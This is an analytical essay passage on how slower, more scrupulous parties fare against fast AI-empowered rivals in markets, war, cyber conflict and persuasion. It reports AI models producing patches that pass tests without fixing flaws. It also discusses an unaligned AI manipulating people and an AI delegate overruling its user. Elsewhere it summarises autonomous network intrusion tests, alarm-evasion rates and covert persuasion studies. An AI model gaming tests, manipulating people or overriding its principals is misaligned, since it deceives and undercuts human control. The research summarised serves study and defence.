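Hirsch expected positional competition to spread as countries grew richer. Once most people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs, which growth cannot provide for everyone. Because more people can afford to compete for these goods, Hirsch thought the positional part of the economy would grow relative to the material part (Claassen 2009, *Scarcity*).

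The evidence is mixed. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), which shares its title with an essay by Keynes, objects that people spend more and more on goods such as health care, whose value few would call relative. Another of Hirsch's sons, Philip, writes in *Note Biografiche* that competition over education in East and Southeast Asia may be older than in Europe or North America. Culture and advertising seem to matter as well as wealth.

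AI could test the claim in a new way by making almost everything that machines can produce very cheap. Imas expects spending to move towards goods that people value for their human maker or their exclusivity. He calls this the relational sector, which includes teaching and nursing as well as art. He argues that the desire for what others lack is hard to satisfy because it is comparative. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "status games economy" in which proof of human involvement itself becomes a luxury.

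Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that this will absorb much of people's money. In a 2026 conversation with Imas and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that, with automation, people would get their fill of yurts, yoghurt and horse-like transport and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. His central guess is that the same will happen again.

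Their disagreement comes down to how fast people tire of automated goods as they get more of them. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, if the quantity of automated goods doubles and the value of one more unit falls by more than half, total spending on those goods falls relative to spending on what is still scarce. If the value falls by less than half, automated goods take a growing share. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, reaches much the same result in a model of a whole economy, where the income from owning scarce things rises with automation only if real spending on the automated good falls. Even a price near zero doesn't guarantee that spending will fall, because people may buy enough more to offset the lower price.

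Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk, even though the number of transistors has multiplied trillions of times. Yet an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had given it more valuable uses. Imas himself says economists lack the data on consumer demand to predict which pattern will prevail.

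If Imas is right, slow producers may do better than Hirsch's argument suggests. In another of his experiments, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-made one by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that an AI could always make another. Fast producers gain little by handing work to machines if buyers are paying for human work. The experiment only covered prints, and this preference would protect people who sell such goods, not people who want to buy them.

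A slow-growing buyer is in a harder position, since the price of anything scarce depends on what faster-growing rivals can pay. In Song's model, once people have had enough of the automated good, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset. A party with 2% of the purchasing power and 10% of the land therefore gets to use between 2% and 10% of the land. If its income falls behind, it loses less than a tenant would, because it already owns some of the land.

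## War and cyber conflict

The case against slow decisions looks stronger in war than in almost any other kind of competition. An owner of scarce land can fall behind in income and still use the land, provided that nobody takes it by force. In war, existing holdings are also at stake, so a party that loses one contest may lose everything else too. The opponent can also choose when the contest starts.

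### Why speed can decide a fight

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned strategist, described combat as a cycle called the OODA loop, in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. Every action changes the situation, so the other side has to observe again. Suppose one side completes the cycle in five minutes and the other takes twenty. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw, the faster side has acted about four times, and the slower side's shells land on a position its opponent has left. In Boyd's view, a side that keeps falling behind like this becomes confused and eventually stops functioning.

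Speed can also let one side hit before the other replies. Suppose two tanks take turns to fire until one destroys the other, and each shot succeeds with probability p. The first tank wins if it hits at once. If both miss, it is back where it started. Its chance of winning, W, therefore satisfies

W = p + (1 − p)² × W

which gives W = 1/(2 − p). If each shot has a 10% chance of success, the tank that fires first wins 53% of the time. At 80% it wins 83% of the time, and with perfect aim it always wins. Being a second late costs little with crude weapons and a great deal with accurate ones.

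A defence can also run out of human attention. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each incoming drone, and an attack lasts five minutes. One operator can check ten drones. If forty arrive, thirty get through unchecked, so an attacker can beat a careful operator just by sending more. Three more operators could check the rest. But extra operators don't help against a missile that arrives 20 seconds after the radar picks it up, because each check still takes 30 seconds.

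### Tactical and strategic speed

Tactical speed is how fast a force finds and hits targets in a fight, which usually takes seconds or hours. Strategic speed is how fast a government chooses its war aims, builds weapons, trains people to use them and makes peace, which takes weeks or years. An advantage in tactical speed doesn't always produce a quick victory.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that a targeting platform called Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times as many as they could have managed before. These strikes did not end the war, and the pace then fell. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the opening pace. Al-Monitor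 (2026) likewise reports that the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war and had to find later targets as they went.

Militaries also differ in how fast they learn to use a new tool. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security experts, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast who cannot open his jaw. A military that takes five years to approve new software fights at a disadvantage in the meantime, however quickly the software reacts.

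A slow principal can keep strategic decisions for people and let machines handle tactical ones. For example, a parliament can debate for months whether to join a war while its country's air defences react to missiles in seconds. This fails when a strategic decision must be made as quickly as a tactical one, as when a radar operator has one minute to decide whether to shoot down another country's aircraft.

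### Drones and targeting software

Drones accounted for about 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to the country's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (cited in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A pilot typically steers such a drone by live video. Radio jamming can cut the link before the drone arrives, and it then usually misses. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch without the link.

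The benefit of guidance that works under jamming depends on how much jamming there is. If jamming would otherwise stop three drones in four, guidance that always works quadruples the number of hits. If it would stop only one in ten, such guidance increases hits by about 11%. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency report, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

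Ukrainian forces also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A side that refuses to let software finish an attack can therefore still defeat jamming. However, cable doesn't let a pilot fly more drones at once, because each drone needs a pilot until it hits, and it limits how far the drone can fly. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival against ethics, a choice that cable has made easier for the National Guard.

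Targeting software speeds up an earlier stage. According to the Arms Control Association, Palantir's Maven system gathers and combines information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Careful checking may still be possible at a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, because different people can check different targets at the same time. Half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of work, or 21 people working round the clock.

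Many targets can wait for human checking. The White House count included about 1,450 industrial targets, and an hour's delay makes very little difference to a strike on a factory. It also included 1,500 air-defence targets, and a mobile launcher may drive away while officers discuss it.

People disagree about how carefully anyone checked the targets in Iran. The White House claimed all were legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. According to media reports cited by Al-Monitor, the first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Critics blamed overreliance on AI, and some experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* fear that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. The school's inclusion does not settle whether AI was to blame, because an out-of-date map can mislead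 a human planner as easily as a computer. But if a military strikes ten times as many targets with the same number of checkers, each target gets a tenth of the attention. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that militaries risk giving up human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

### When approval takes too long

Missile defence is the clearest case of militaries cutting back human approval because it was too slow. A missile that travels at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 100 kilometres in 67 seconds. In that time, defenders must detect and identify it, then launch an interceptor that reaches it. The American Patriot system can therefore choose targets and fire automatically while its crew watches and can intervene. Israel's Iron Dome also automatically calculates where each rocket will land, so defenders can ignore those heading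 for empty ground and save interceptors for the rest.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, for missiles and shot them down, killing all three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, but many of the coalition's own aircraft were flying over Iraq.

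People in a hurry can also misidentify something harmless as a threat. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Operators are prone to automation bias, trusting a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In some tasks, human control adds danger. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the take-off angle more reliably than they can. The pilots still watch closely and remain responsible. Kahn notes that US policy on military AI calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, not human control of every action.

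A slow actor does better to apply its judgment when it has time. Hours before an attack, officers can decide which kinds of target a weapon may hit, where and for how long it may operate, and what should make it stop. A ten-second approval at the moment of firing still delays the shot by ten seconds and may add almost no judgment.

### Doubts about fast wars

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), doubt that AI will bring quick robotic wars. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information. A decision also needs judgment about what matters, such as whether destroying a bridge is worth cutting off a town. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, because enemies hide and lie, and allies disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay also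 expect rivals to attack each other's data and judgment, so they predict friction and uncertainty instead of sudden shifts in power.

Part of this argument is out of date. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, so machines make choices about means that seemed to need people in 2022. The part about aims has held up better, since a government can't learn from sensor data how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. But it can often decide that before the battle, in the rules it gives its forces. The need for human judgment then causes delay only when a choice comes up in battle that nobody foresaw.

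In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz worries that fast autonomous weapons could make crises less stable. If two countries both expect the first blow to decide a war, each has a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer peace. The tank duel illustrates how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a country values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and continued peace at 0.9. With weapons that succeed 80% of the time, it has an 83% chance of victory if it strikes first and a 17% chance if its rival does. It therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above about 9%. With weapons that succeed 10% of the time, that threshold rises to about 88%.

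Horowitz also stresses how hard it is to know what a rival's software can do, which encourages each side to assume the worst. Visible slowness can help, because a rival that knows Slow cannot launch a surprise attack overnight has less reason to strike first out of fear. It doesn't help against an aggressor that wants war anyway.

### Offence and defence

The offence-defence balance describes whether the technology and terrain of the day make it easier to attack or to defend. One common measure is how many dollars an attacker has to spend to overcome each dollar of defence. Call that number k. Slowness makes each dollar of defence less effective, so let s be the fraction of its effectiveness that remains. The attacker then needs only k × s dollars for each of Slow's. Against a rival with the same budget, Slow can hold as long as

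k × s > 1

If k is 3, Slow can lose nearly two thirds of its effectiveness and still defend itself successfully. If k is 1.1, losing a tenth is enough to defeat it. If k is below 1, even a fast defender loses to an equally strong attacker, and each side's best protection is to attack first.

Slowness also penalises defenders more than attackers, because a slow attacker can plan for a year and pick the date, while a slow defender has to react on the attacker's timetable. Defences that need no fresh orders are therefore more useful to Slow than to Fast. A minefield is the extreme case, because it reacts instantly without anyone making a decision. But mines harm farmers as well as soldiers, so a restrained government may refuse to lay them. Distance also protects a defender without requiring a decision, on Earth and perhaps far more in space.

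AI could raise or lower k. Swarms of cheap drones can overwhelm expensive air defences, which lowers k. Drones also make it very hard for an army to cross open ground unseen, which raises k for the side holding a line. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly for most of the time since late 2022, even though drones can strike within minutes of spotting a target.

### Weapons that can wait

A nuclear force that can survive an attack is the main counterexample to the claim that slowness is fatal in war. A country has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. The attacker then gains nothing by being quick, because retaliation a week later would be as terrible as retaliation within the hour. The country's leaders therefore have time to find out whether an alarm is real.

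Leaders may need time to check whether a warning of attack is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. He was right, and the warning had been triggered by sunlight on clouds. Waiting is harder when missiles are in fixed silos, because an enemy knows where to aim and a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. Leaders who fear losing their silos may feel they have to launch on a warning.

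Submarines reduce that pressure because they are hard to find. Suppose a country has six at sea and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one. The attacker would find all six only once in 64 tries. Even with a 90% chance of finding each, it would miss at least one 47% of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. This assumes that finding one submarine doesn't help the attacker find the next, but a breakthrough in detection might expose all six together.

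Pruet and colleagues explore that danger by imagining that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the class's service life. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and AI might also speed up progress in hiding submarines. But if detection outpaced concealment, countries that had been able to wait would again have a reason to hurry.

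A leader can decide in advance whether to launch a second strike, so retaliation doesn't require the leader to act quickly or even to survive. Each British prime minister, for example, writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can take time to decide, and the commanders act on the letter only after such an attack.

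Nuclear weapons deter only attacks that a government could credibly threaten to answer with nuclear war. That probably excludes the seizure of a few border villages, and it certainly excludes a cyberattack on a supermarket.

### Cyber attacks at machine speed

AI has made it much quicker and cheaper to break into a computer network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed, though nobody had planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

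Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's could begin after staff go home on Friday and end well before they return on Monday.

The test favoured the attackers in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. An earlier AISI report notes that attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms in its simulated networks. Alarms might matter a good deal, because GPT-6 Astra is not much better at avoiding them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra's average success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, against 51% for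 Sol. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Attacks outside the laboratory are rising too, though from a low base. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had combined software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but the tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than a person, and cost little to run.

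The security firm Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September. In the cases it documented, people still chose the targets, and AI helped with tactics and execution. Criminals thus divided the work much as a slow principal would with a fast delegate.

### Repairs wait for people

AI can find flaws in software much faster than people can repair them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives outside researchers access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who used Anthropic's public records from early November. The project had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic's register listed 7,349 of them, of which 5,276 remained after Garrity removed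 duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of those, 217 were marked as fixed, another 4,866 had gone to the people who maintain the software, and 193 had not yet reached them.

A broader count shows more repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, including those whose maintainers never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, and the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 629 is about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported.

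People are the bottleneck at several stages. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which moved the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34 and concluded that 19 were not security flaws, though each had taken some of his time.

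Using AI to write the repairs does not yet remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. The models seldom managed both, and often left some routes open or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The study covered only six difficult flaws, and stronger models have appeared since. But it helps explain why attackers gain more from delegation for now. An attacker's AI can fail twenty times and still be useful if it succeeds once, while a single bad repair may break a program that millions of people use.

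Organisations are also slow to install each repair once it is available. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports Rapid7's finding that attackers began to exploit serious flaws an average of three days after the flaws became public. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median of 87 days for organisations to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. The gap is about twelve weeks, though the figures are not perfectly comparable because the Moody's data are from February 2026 and the Rapid7 figure is from the summer.

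### How slow defenders can hold

Defenders can close most of the gap with attackers without thinking as fast as they do. The NCSC wrote in its November warning that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An AI agent can now find in minutes the forgotten keys and unprotected connections that used to go unnoticed for years, so the penalty falls mainly on organisations that neglect these weaknesses.

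Connecting fewer systems to the internet helps a lot. If each connected system has a 1% chance of having an open flaw on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 systems and about 10% with ten. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after the Zero Energy results, NCSC told all organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

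Nobody can patch everything in hours, but attackers use only a small share of flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) advises defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the affected systems are and how much damage could follow. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in its summer quarter, or about one every two days, which people can keep up with. Of these, 34 required neither a login nor a mistake by a user, so they belong near the top of the ranking.

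An organisation can also make urgent decisions in advance. A company's board can take a year over its security strategy if it has already told its engineers to install critical patches the same night and to disconnect any machine that behaves suspiciously. Current attack tools are noisy, which makes suspicious behaviour easier to spot, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Backups that an intruder cannot reach make the damage from a successful attack less permanent, but they can't undo the theft of secrets.

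Maintainers can ask for evidence before they spend time on a report. Cornelißen runs a small service that checks every flaw before reporting it and includes a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the figures come from the service's founder, but anyone who sends reports can use the same method.

Defenders lose little by refusing to attack others in cyber conflict. A hospital that won't break into its attackers' computers is no easier to break into as a result. An intelligence agency that reports every software flaw it discovers gives up a weapon each time, but fixing the flaw also protects its own country's hospitals.

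## Persuasion: when the contested thing is what people want

Persuasion differs from war and hacking because it works on the people who decide what a party wants. A company's owners will want stolen designs back, but they may give the designs away if someone convinces them that they are worthless. Slow's AI can guard the copper mine while Slow's people think, but during those months Fast can send those people well-chosen arguments for selling it cheaply. If they are persuaded, Slow's AI will arrange the sale if it is faithful to them.

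### People as a point of attack

Christiano sees two ways persuasion could make the strategy-stealing assumption fail. People may be a further weak point for a rival to attack, and some values may be easier to spread than others.

Vulnerability to persuasion matters even between parties with equally good AI. Suppose Slow faces an unaligned AI with the same resources. The AI can attack Slow's machines and property, and it can also try to manipulate Slow's people. Slow can attack only the AI's machines and property, because no argument will change the AI's goal, however persuasive Slow's own AI is. Two groups of humans are both vulnerable to persuasion, unless one of them has stopped listening to the other.

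Asymmetric persuasion can hurt a party even when everyone is equally exposed to it. Suppose two movements of equal size have equally capable AI. Each year one converts 10% of the other's members, while the other, whose message takes longer to explain, converts only 5%. After a year they have 52.5% and 47.5% of the members, and they eventually settle at two thirds and one third. The argument for copying a rival assumed that competitors differ only in what they would do with their winnings. Here that difference determines how much they win, so the smaller movement gains nothing by copying its rival's methods.

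Some of this asymmetry might be welcome. If true and humane ideas spread faster because they survive examination, it is right that the other side loses members. But which ideas spread most easily also depends on the technology people use to talk to each other, and there is no reason to expect the catchiest values to be the best ones.

Wei Dai's objection that a delegate inherits its user's mistakes is strongest when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied in the comments that the delegate should serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, including the preference to stay well informed and in control. Slow's AI might then refuse to sell the mine if it judged that a manipulator was behind the request. Another commenter objected that people would often disagree with their more reflective selves, since reflection is meant to change their views, and so would be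 unhappy with their AI. Christiano thought that a well-calibrated AI would be right on average when it overruled its user.

It would need a way to tell a manipulated change of mind from a sincere one, though, which is especially hard for moral questions because nobody has a set of known correct answers to train it on.

Wei Dai and Christiano also disagree about how much value people could lose by deliberating badly. Wei Dai guessed that it could be more than half of the future's potential value, for instance if people accept a persuasive bad idea and then tell their AIs to lock it in. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He expected the avoidable losses to come mainly from people's ability to make a bad view permanent, so he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

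### The price of not listening

Slow's people could protect themselves by refusing to listen to outsiders, but outsiders often notice their mistakes, and they can't settle a disagreement with people they won't listen to. One commenter on Christiano's decoupling proposal imagined small groups whose members trust each other and deliberate well, but whose insights don't spread because the groups distrust one another. Christiano accepted that the line between deliberation and competition blurs when groups deliberate by talking to each other. He suggested agreements not to manipulate, made across a society or within separate communities. Wei Dai replied that almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation or enforce a ban on it.

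Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Wei Dai's prediction that systems will find the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience, and that nobody could then join a discussion without putting their values at risk. It also suggests that most people may already live in such a world, and cope by dismissing clever arguments and looking at who is making them. This habit takes little effort, but people who rely on it will also dismiss sound arguments from strangers.

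### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Across 707 issues, a typical conversation moved opinion 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

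The researchers tested what made models more persuasive. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, while information about the listener added only 0.4. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and also worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. The developers' later rounds of training, which shape how a model behaves, could matter more than its size, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. A small model that anyone can download improved from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. A scrupulous party therefore can't assume that rivals with little money will be unable to persuade well.

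In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI that argued for one of them. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the AI moved ratings by "a couple of percentage points", which is small but substantially more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the result may not carry over to real campaigns.

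Comparisons of AI with human persuaders used to give mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found no significant difference overall, although the results depended heavily on the model, the subject and whether people could reply. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI beat paid online workers who could earn a bonus for persuading well. Those workers had no special skill, so the result did not show how AI compares with experts.

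Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents: the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, staff from a professional fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Each persuader chatted by text with people who didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI shifted opinion 5.6 points more than the tournament winners, 5.9 more than the fundraisers and 4.6 more than the debaters, who shifted it by 8.3 points. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

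The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. At full speed it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, and its lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half.

This clearly penalises slowness, but only for a party that insists on human speakers. Slow's people can take a year to choose their position and then have an AI argue for it at full speed. Delegation helps them much less when they are the audience, because they still have to judge what they hear.

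### Whether facts do the work

In both of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the number of factual claims. In their 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. In 2026, they counted about 37 such claims per conversation with the full-speed AI and 12 with the slowed one. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups in the first two 2026 experiments, and after adjusting for it, they found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

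This correlation doesn't show why claims persuade people. Each one might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its items. Facts also seem better at changing opinions than at getting people to act, since earlier work by the same team found information-heavy conversations less effective at moving people to political action. The type of fact may matter, though. In the 2026 study, an AI that explained what a donation would achieve persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with 7 pence more for professional fundraisers.

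The claims also don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt lied to. In 2025, fact-checkers and AI tools rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

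If persuasion works mostly through facts, a truthful party can still use the main method. Its disadvantage depends on how many true claims it can find for its side and on whether the other side's false claims go unanswered. An AI can search a large literature for true claims, but it cannot find many for a position that the evidence is against.

### What honesty costs

There is limited evidence for the claim in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. In the 2025 experiments, a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison provides little evidence about a campaign that lies freely.

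The most persuasive combination made 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, and had an effect of 15.9 points. At 0.3 points per claim, leaving out the six or seven inaccurate ones would reduce the effect by roughly 2 points, or an eighth, and by less if the party found true claims to replace them. Comparing two versions of GPT-4o gives a larger estimate. The newer version was more persuasive, at 11.8 points against 8.6, but the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A truthful party that had to use the older version would lose about a quarter of the effect. The two versions differ in other ways too, so accuracy may not explain the gap.

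How much persuasiveness a party loses by being honest also depends on whether its case is true. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) by telling an AI to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. In many conversations, the model ended up arguing against the conspiracy. Even when it argued for the conspiracy, it persuaded people less than an AI without that restriction. It still raised belief somewhat, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

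A party that wants to be fair as well as truthful also has to give up arguments that mislead by omission. Such arguments can be built on accurate claims, as Rand notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Trying to be truthful may not prevent inaccuracy. According to Nature Asia, the models in the voter experiments spread uneven inaccuracies even with explicit instructions to stay truthful, because their knowledge was better on some subjects than others.

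Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage of its own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims were more persuasive than false ones when people could discuss them, but not when people only received a hint. Human persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false. This advantage may not apply to political opinions, where claims are harder to test and a listener may know nothing about the subject.

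The largest measured loss of persuasive effect comes from disclosing one's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved opinion by 12.6 points. Labelling the content as AI-generated made little difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Those instructions included an order to hide the goal. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, so disclosure might weaken its persuasion less.

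The table converts these figures into a share of influence against an unrestrained rival, using Tullock's formula with r = 1 and treating points of opinion as effective effort.

| Restraint | Shift without it | Shift with it | Share against an unrestrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out inaccurate claims | 15.9 | about 13.9 | 47% |
| Using the more accurate GPT-4o | 11.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Using coached human debaters | 13.8 | 9.7 | 41% |
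| Revealing purpose and instructions | 12.6 | 6.3 | 33% |

These penalties are moderate, and the one for simple truthfulness is small. But the value of r is a guess, and each participant in these experiments heard only one side. An honest party that gets to reply could lower its penalty by pointing out its rival's falsehoods. Even a small disadvantage can decide a vote on a single question. Disclosure stops being a disadvantage if a law requires it of everyone, because both sides then lose half their effect. The EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, but not to reveal what they are trying to achieve.

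### AI as a defence

Warnings seem to work about as well as disclosure, and they don't depend on the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that AI can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their opinions by 48%. A version that also revealed which side the AI would take did no better. Participants' overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

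Suspicion can hurt honest persuaders as well. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, argued for the consensus view of academic economists. It was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased, so a rival could weaken an honest AI just by accusing it of bias.

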